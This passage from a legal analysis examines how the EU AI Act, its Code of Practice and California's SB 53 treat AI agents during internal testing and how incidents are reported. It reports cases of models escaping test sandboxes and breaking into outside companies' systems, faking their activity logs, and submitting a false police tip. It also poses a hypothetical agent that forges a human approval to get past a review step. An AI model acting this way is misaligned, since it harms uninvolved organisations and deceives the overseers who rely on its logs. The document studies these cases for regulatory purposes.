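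*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that the article on the Act's scope supports the same conclusion. Article 2(1)(a) covers AI systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", which can include supplying a system for the provider's own use. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market.

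On the market reading, the AI Act does not regulate how a company tests an unreleased agent, although laws on hacking and data protection still apply.

The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes this as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, to gather data and verify conformity. The limit fits better when a developer deliberately lets an unreleased agent negotiate with real businesses by email. An agent that escapes from a simulated network also acts on the real world, but the limit fits that case less well because the developer didn't plan to test the agent there.

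### The whole lifecycle

The European Commission's guidelines set a much earlier starting point, with a model's lifecycle beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). The Commission says the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply from that point until the model is retired, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. This can be called the lifecycle reading.

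Signatories to the Code likewise agree to assess and mitigate risks during development, before a model is on the market, and to proceed with developing or using it only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also tell the AI Office how they use a model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The Code lists a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and a company would most likely use that ability internally first.

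The Act gives some support to the view that it applies before a model is released. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can fall due before training starts, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply at all before release. The Act also requires adversarial testing, and the Code instructs signatories to test versions with few or no safeguards. It would be odd if the law required such tests but did not cover how safely the company ran them.

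These arguments work much better for models that a company sells than for models it keeps to itself. Pistillo distinguishes a provider's duties while developing a model it will sell from the question of whether the Act covers a model it never sells. The Commission can reasonably ask a company that sells a model how it handled the risks during development, while it needs a legal basis to regulate an unsold model at all. Neither the guidelines nor the Code can supply that basis. The guidelines don't bind the courts and can't widen the Act's scope. The Code is voluntary, and the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the Code.

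A company testing a new version of a model already on sale has the weakest claim to the exemption. The Commission regards the new version as the same model, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this holds for development both before and after release. On that view, the company isn't testing the model "before" it reaches the market.

### When the company's own staff use the agent

An agent that employees use for their daily work is no longer just being tested. Companies may use an agent this way for a long time before releasing it. Pistillo's example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which was available inside the company for six months before its release.

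Under Recital 97, a model becomes part of an AI system once further components are added to it. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Since "putting into service" includes supply "for own use in the Union", Pistillo argues that an internal agent can bring its model under the Act even if no customer uses it. Almost every useful internal agent would qualify, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much work.

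Under an exception in the recital, the model duties don't apply if a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that sorts the company's meeting notes might qualify. One that writes the code for a product on sale probably doesn't, and one that screens the company's job applicants affects their rights. However, the next sentence of the recital states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so the exception may have little effect for a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Still, a recital can help a court interpret the articles but can't add duties to them.

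Whether the Act applies also depends on where the agent and its output are used. If engineers use the agent in Paris, that counts as use in the EU, even if the developer is in San Francisco. If only the Californian staff use it, the Act could still apply when the company uses the agent's output in the EU, for example by sending the agent's research results to the Paris office.

A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows the distinction between scientific and product-oriented research from the EU's chemicals regulation. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. The AI equivalent might be training a small model to behave deceptively in order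 to study it. Improving the training process for the next commercial model would be product-oriented.

Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful test, since particle physics is both scientific and enormous. EU data protection law also supports a broader definition of scientific research, one that includes privately funded work and technological development. Even under a broad definition, the September agent doesn't qualify for the research exemption, because the developer built it to sell and research therefore isn't its sole purpose. An engineer's use of it for an experiment doesn't change that.

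### Agents that left their test environments

Accidents in the summer of 2026 forced companies to confront these questions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking skills, reached the internet, and broken into Hugging Face's production systems to get the test answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and left off its usual filters to measure their maximum ability. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its systems.

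OpenAI later added that, in a small number of cases, its models had also used accounts on other public services. It found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests that involved an outside partner's environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and that a misunderstanding with the partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

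Google followed on 18 September. Soares reports that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise.

The legal position of these tests depends partly on whether the models were already on sale:

| Company | Model | On the market? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Internal research prototype | No, and never meant for release |
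| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, from April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | No, and not meant for general release |
| Google | A Gemini model | Unclear |

In its statement, OpenAI contrasted Sol with a "pre-release" model, and Zeng and colleagues were already running Sol on puzzle games in July. Tech Jacks Solutions gives 16 April as the release date of Opus 4.7. If Anthropic ran its test before then, the model was still unreleased.

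OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach to both Sol and the prototype. This complicates any legal case, because a regulator may have to work out how much Sol, the released model, contributed. If the prototype was mostly responsible, OpenAI can argue that the breach came from research on a model that was never on the market.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, Reuters reported (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later its enforcement powers took effect. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can now:

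- demand documents and information from the provider (Article 91);
- evaluate the model itself, with access through an API or to the source code (Article 92);
- require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider risks a fine for breaking the Act's rules on models, ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or failing to take a required measure. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

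Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That depends on reading the Act as covering a model's whole lifecycle, including the period before release, because Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate "general-purpose AI models" and Article 3(63) excludes prototypes from that term.

The market-based measures are even less useful against a model that nobody sells, because a company can't withdraw or recall a prototype it never put on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that providers can say they have shut a model down and moved on to another. OpenAI's response to the breach illustrates this concern, since it deactivated and encrypted its prototype. Pandit therefore thinks regulators should focus on preventing the next incident. He suggests clarifying which safeguards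 regulators could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

Enforcement began with the formal requests of 24 August, which Mätzler describes. They went to more than 30 providers and covered how companies secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release. In early October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

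### The October dispute

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches (summarised in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers objected that the Act does not apply to testing because of its research exemption.

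Soares had found a similar split among experts in September. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said experts haven't agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers when a company is still testing a model. He described the Act as product legislation, built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient and that the AI Office mainly lacks political backing, resources and expertise. But he spoke of restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market", which doesn't settle how the powers apply to unreleased ones.

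The Commission already appears to think that the Act covers tests inside a company. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a required report under the Act about an accident in May. During testing, OpenAI's models had escaped and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

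The last point could be important because the Act's duties concern systemic risks, which must significantly affect the EU market. Break-ins at three American companies would be weak evidence of such an effect on their own. The Commission could answer that they matter mainly as a warning, since a model that can break into three companies by accident could do much more harm if an attacker used it.

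Timing could also help the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their breaches in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. They already had duties then, but they could argue that the Commission can't punish earlier conduct. A case about safeguards that were still inadequate after 2 August would avoid that argument.

The Commission's case looks strongest for Sol, and for Opus 4.7 if the test came after its release. The companies could argue that customers never had the tested versions, which had fewer refusals and no filters. But a provider has to assess the risks of those versions to know what its model can do, and the Code counts them as part of the model. For the two internal prototypes, the market reading fits the text better. An isolated hacking test isn't a model's first use for its intended purpose, so it doesn't put a system into service, and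 recital 97 doesn't bring the prototype under the Act. A court could still prefer the lifecycle reading, since the Act aims to prevent large-scale harm, which a dangerous prototype can cause even if it has no customers.

### The developer's summer

The running example differs from the hardest real cases because the March model was on the market all summer.

| What the developer does | Market reading of the AI Act | Lifecycle reading of the AI Act | SB 53 |
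|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the new scaffold on the March weights in June | Model duties apply, because the model has been on sale since March | Model duties apply | Covered by the framework |
| Tests the retrained weights in July | Arguably exempt until the September launch | Model duties apply, because it is the same model | Covered by the framework |
| Lets engineers in Paris and California use the agent in August | Disputed, and depends on whether internal use puts the agent into service | Model duties apply | Covered by the framework, with a review first if the use is extensive |
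| Tests a separate prototype that it will never sell | Exempt | Model duties apply, but with no market access to restrict | Covered by the framework if the training compute passes 10^26 operations |

The scaffold is part of an AI system, so in June and July the Act's rules for systems don't apply to it on either reading. The retrained weights are the most contested case. Under the market reading, the developer would say it was testing something no customer could get. The Commission would reply that Article 2(8) protects work on models "prior to" their release, and that this model was released in March.

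Suppose that in July a tester mistakenly connects the practice network to the internet, and the agent on the retrained weights gets into a German hospital supplier's server. Under the market reading, the developer may have broken other laws but not its duties under the AI Act, at least for the test itself. Under the lifecycle reading, the AI Office could ask why the developer ran a model with known hacking skills without checking the network, and whether the model's systemic risk was still acceptable.

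The developer would probably also have to revisit the March risk assessment, because such an incident is one of the Code's grounds for updating a Model Report. It might have to do so even if it cancelled the September launch.

The developer plans to sell the agent, so it has little to gain from the exemption. Before the launch, it must finish any assessment that the new tools require, and the summer's tests will supply most of the evidence. Once the agent is on sale, the AI Office can ask for the test results whichever reading is right. It is safer to check the test networks before June, complete the internal-use review before August and keep a record of both.

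A company that keeps its best agent for its own research has a stronger reason to rely on the market reading. It would still have duties under SB 53, but in the EU it might have no duties to the AI Office for that agent until a court or a new law settled the question.

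## Monitoring released agents and reporting incidents

Under the Code, the developer of the September agent must monitor the model from the day it goes on the market until the developer retires it. Both laws also require the developer to report the most serious incidents to the authorities, but they define those incidents so differently that an event can be reportable under one law but not the other.

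### What the Code requires after release

Under Measure 3.5, the developer collects information on its model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects to judge whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Samwald and colleagues list eleven possible methods, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories must take the list into account but can choose which methods to use.

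The developer has less choice about its own products. A signatory that provides or deploys AI systems containing its own model must monitor the model as part of those systems, so the developer must track what the September agent does with its browser, code and helpers. The duty should also cover its engineers' use of the agent at work, because a company that uses its own agent is deploying it.

The developer must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. For cyber offence, the most capable version is almost certainly the agent, so access to a plain chat version wouldn't be enough. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

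SB 53 has no separate monitoring duty, but a large developer's framework must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

### What a developer can and cannot see

The September agent runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can record whole sessions, including every page the agent opened and every approval a user gave. Privacy law and customer contracts limit how long the developer may keep those records and who may read them.

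The downstream company's scaffold runs outside the developer's systems, but the API still sends the developer the instructions, the tool descriptions, every tool call the model writes and whatever results the scaffold returns. A long hacking session would leave a recognisable trail of commands and error messages in this traffic.

The developer can't see what happens after the model's text leaves its servers. Suppose the model writes an instruction to run a pump at 80%, the scaffold answers "done", and the pump then floods a building. The developer's logs show only "done", not the flood or whether a person approved the instruction. The downstream company might also give its tools uninformative names, or send half of the job to another company's model. If a customer runs a licensed copy of the weights on its own computers, the developer sees nothing unless the customer shares its logs.

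Measure 9.1 partly makes up for this by having signatories check other sources, including police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell downstream companies, users and others how to report incidents to the signatory or the authorities. Samwald and colleagues warn that people often lose or overwrite the relevant information before a provider learns of an incident, so providers need to keep records beforehand. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

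Even a company that holds all the logs can overlook an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January 2026 break-in that the company found only in August because its first search missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This turned up nothing else as severe.

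Delays like this matter legally because a company's reporting deadline starts only when it learns of the incident, so a company that searches less thoroughly will have fewer deadlines to meet.

### Two definitions of a reportable incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

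- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines in days and also has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. Each deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

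In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

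A developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Event | EU deadline under the Code | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only as part of a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) |
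| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Only if weight theft injures someone, or as part of a catastrophe |
| A death | 10 days | Only through loss of control or tampering with weights, or as part of a catastrophe |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | Same as for a death |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Only property damage, as part of a catastrophe |
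| Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | No |
| Deceiving the developer to get round monitoring | None, unless it leads to one of the harms above | Yes, if it meets the conditions in the statute |

If a hospital's agent confused two patients' prescriptions and one patient died, the model's provider would have ten days to report the incident in the EU. In California, the provider probably wouldn't have to report it, because the agent made a mistake while doing its job and nobody lost control of it. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could read the phrase narrowly in less obvious cases.

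The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. If an agent is about to cause its first injury and hasn't deceived its developer, the statute doesn't require a warning.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident but defines the term the same way SB 53 does (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

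The Code also requires more detailed reports than California does. California requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Under the Code, the first report must also cover the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the provider's response. The provider must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, must analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed.

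### An agent breaks into another company

Suppose the September agent is researching a market for a customer and breaks into a supplier's server to copy files it couldn't find on the web. Nobody is hurt. The developer learns of the break-in on Monday 2 November 2026.

If the breach is serious, the developer must send the AI Office a first report by Saturday 7 November, because the Code counts calendar days for this deadline. If the case is still unresolved, the developer must send an update by 5 December. If the developer resolves it on 18 December, the final report is due by 16 February 2027.

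The developer might object that the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches and prevails over the Code's, so the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the harms in Article 3(49). This objection is weak if the files contain personal data, because EU data protection rules protect a fundamental right. The Commission also seems to read the reporting duty broadly, since it considers that OpenAI owed it a report on the RubyGems accident in May.

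The developer almost certainly doesn't have to report the July break-in at Hugging Face under California's SB 53. Arnold and Llerena checked the incident against each of the law's reporting categories. Three require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur. Arnold and Llerena thought the deception category might apply, but doubted that a break-in with limited financial damage demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

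State officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack.

KQED points out that California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach but has no comparable rule requiring an AI developer to disclose publicly that its model did the hacking.

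The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers didn't intend SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This position has some merit, because an office that received every minor test failure could easily overlook a serious one. But a successful attack by an AI agent on an uninvolved company isn't minor, and a report with four short answers takes a developer little effort. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures and using wider ones for brief reports like these.

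### An agent deceives its developer

Suppose that in October the developer's engineers let the agent maintain internal software. A review step blocks one of its changes, so the agent edits the log to show that a person approved it. An engineer notices two days later, before any damage occurs.

The agent deceived its developer during ordinary work to get round a control. SB 53 fits this case better than it fits the break-in, but the developer still has to decide whether the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Faking approval for a change to the canteen menu wouldn't, but faking an approval that gave the agent control of the company's security systems might well.

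Arnold and Llerena see this reporting requirement as circular. A developer has to report only if it has already concluded that its model deceived someone and became more dangerous, but a regulator often needs the report to work out whether either is true.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the Hugging Face case in July, public accounts didn't show whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports. It is now more plausible that the deception category applies than it was when Snow spoke on 10 August, though the condition about catastrophic risk remains hard to meet.

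SB 53's evaluation exception applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to provoke the deception. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's test probably falls outside it, because the test was meant to measure hacking skills. KQED described the exception more broadly, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

SB 53's deception category also covers only deception of the frontier developer. It wouldn't apply if a downstream company's agent falsified its logs to fool that company, however dangerous the behaviour.

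In the EU, the faked approval isn't a serious incident, because it led to none of the harms in Article 3(49). Under the Code it could be a near miss, meaning a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories don't have to report near misses as they happen, but if a serious incident follows, the final report must include any related pattern the provider detected, such as data on near misses. If the agent had used its faked approval to copy its own weights to an outside server, the five-day deadline would apply.

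### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

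The police first learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it.

The tip appears to fall outside both laws. It injured nobody and damaged no property. SB 53's deception category requires the model to deceive its developer, but this model misled the police, and false reports are not among the crimes that count towards a catastrophic risk. In the EU, the tip would matter only if it had infringed someone's fundamental rights, which it almost certainly didn't, because it landed in a spam folder. Anthropic doesn't publish the training compute of Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, so it isn't clear that the model is large enough for either set of duties to apply.

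The result in the EU could be different if the September agent had sent a similar tip to a police force in Belgium, naming a real person, and officers had arrested that person. The arrest could well involve an infringement of rights under EU law, and the developer would then have 15 days to report it. In California, the arrest would be reportable only if someone was injured, and even then the developer could dispute that it had lost control of the agent.

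Anthropic disclosed the episode along with others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four groups, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and reaching data behind a paywall or access token. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

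I think it is reasonable that neither law requires a report within days of a single spam message, but the pattern across cases deserves more attention. According to Anthropic, as reported in Fortune, most of the cases involved "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. The same tendency could do real damage in an agent with wider permissions. Arnold and Llerena propose periodic, aggregated reports for events that don't need a rapid response, which would suit these cases well.

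### When the agent belongs to another company

If the downstream company's agent causes a serious incident, the model's developer must report it to the AI Office once it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. This applies even if someone else built the scaffold, because the Code also covers indirect involvement. The developer may need the downstream company's logs to explain the chain of events, and it notes any missing information in its report.

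The downstream company has its own reporting duty only if its agent is high-risk. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where they occurred. The provider must generally report within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For most such agents, this duty will start to apply in December 2027.

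Suppose the downstream company sells a hiring agent in 2028 and the agent posts applicants' medical details on a public website. The downstream company would have to report to a national authority, and the model's developer would have to report to the AI Office if it found that its model contributed. If the same company sold a coding agent that leaked the same data, only the model's developer would have to report under the AI Act, and it might never hear about the leak. The developer could reduce that risk by requiring API customers to notify it promptly of incidents.

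Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models, even if another company built the agent. The downstream company has no such duty, but it or the victim of an attack can report voluntarily, because the Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from members of the public.

### When an incident reopens the risk assessment

A developer may have to update its Model Report after a serious incident or near miss that materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. For example, a dozen cases like Anthropic's would seriously weaken an argument that the agent stops when it meets a restriction. The same cases would support the developer's reasoning if it had relied on a monitor that blocks unapproved form submissions and the monitor had worked each time.

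Incidents at other companies can also count if they involve a "similar model", which the Code defines as one with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, the developer in the running example had to consider whether its own model might do the same. If its March report had treated an unprompted attack on an outside company as implausible, the developer would have needed to revisit the report in July, before the agent launched and even though it had had no incident of its own.

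If a serious incident suggests that the risks of at least one model are no longer acceptable, the signatory must also assess whether its whole framework is still adequate. Under the Code, an incident counts as resolved only once the provider has taken steps to repair the harm where possible and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A developer that compensates the supplier but never examines why its agent broke in must therefore keep sending the AI Office updates every four weeks.

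Under SB 53, a large developer has to do a new risk assessment after an incident only if its own framework provides for one.
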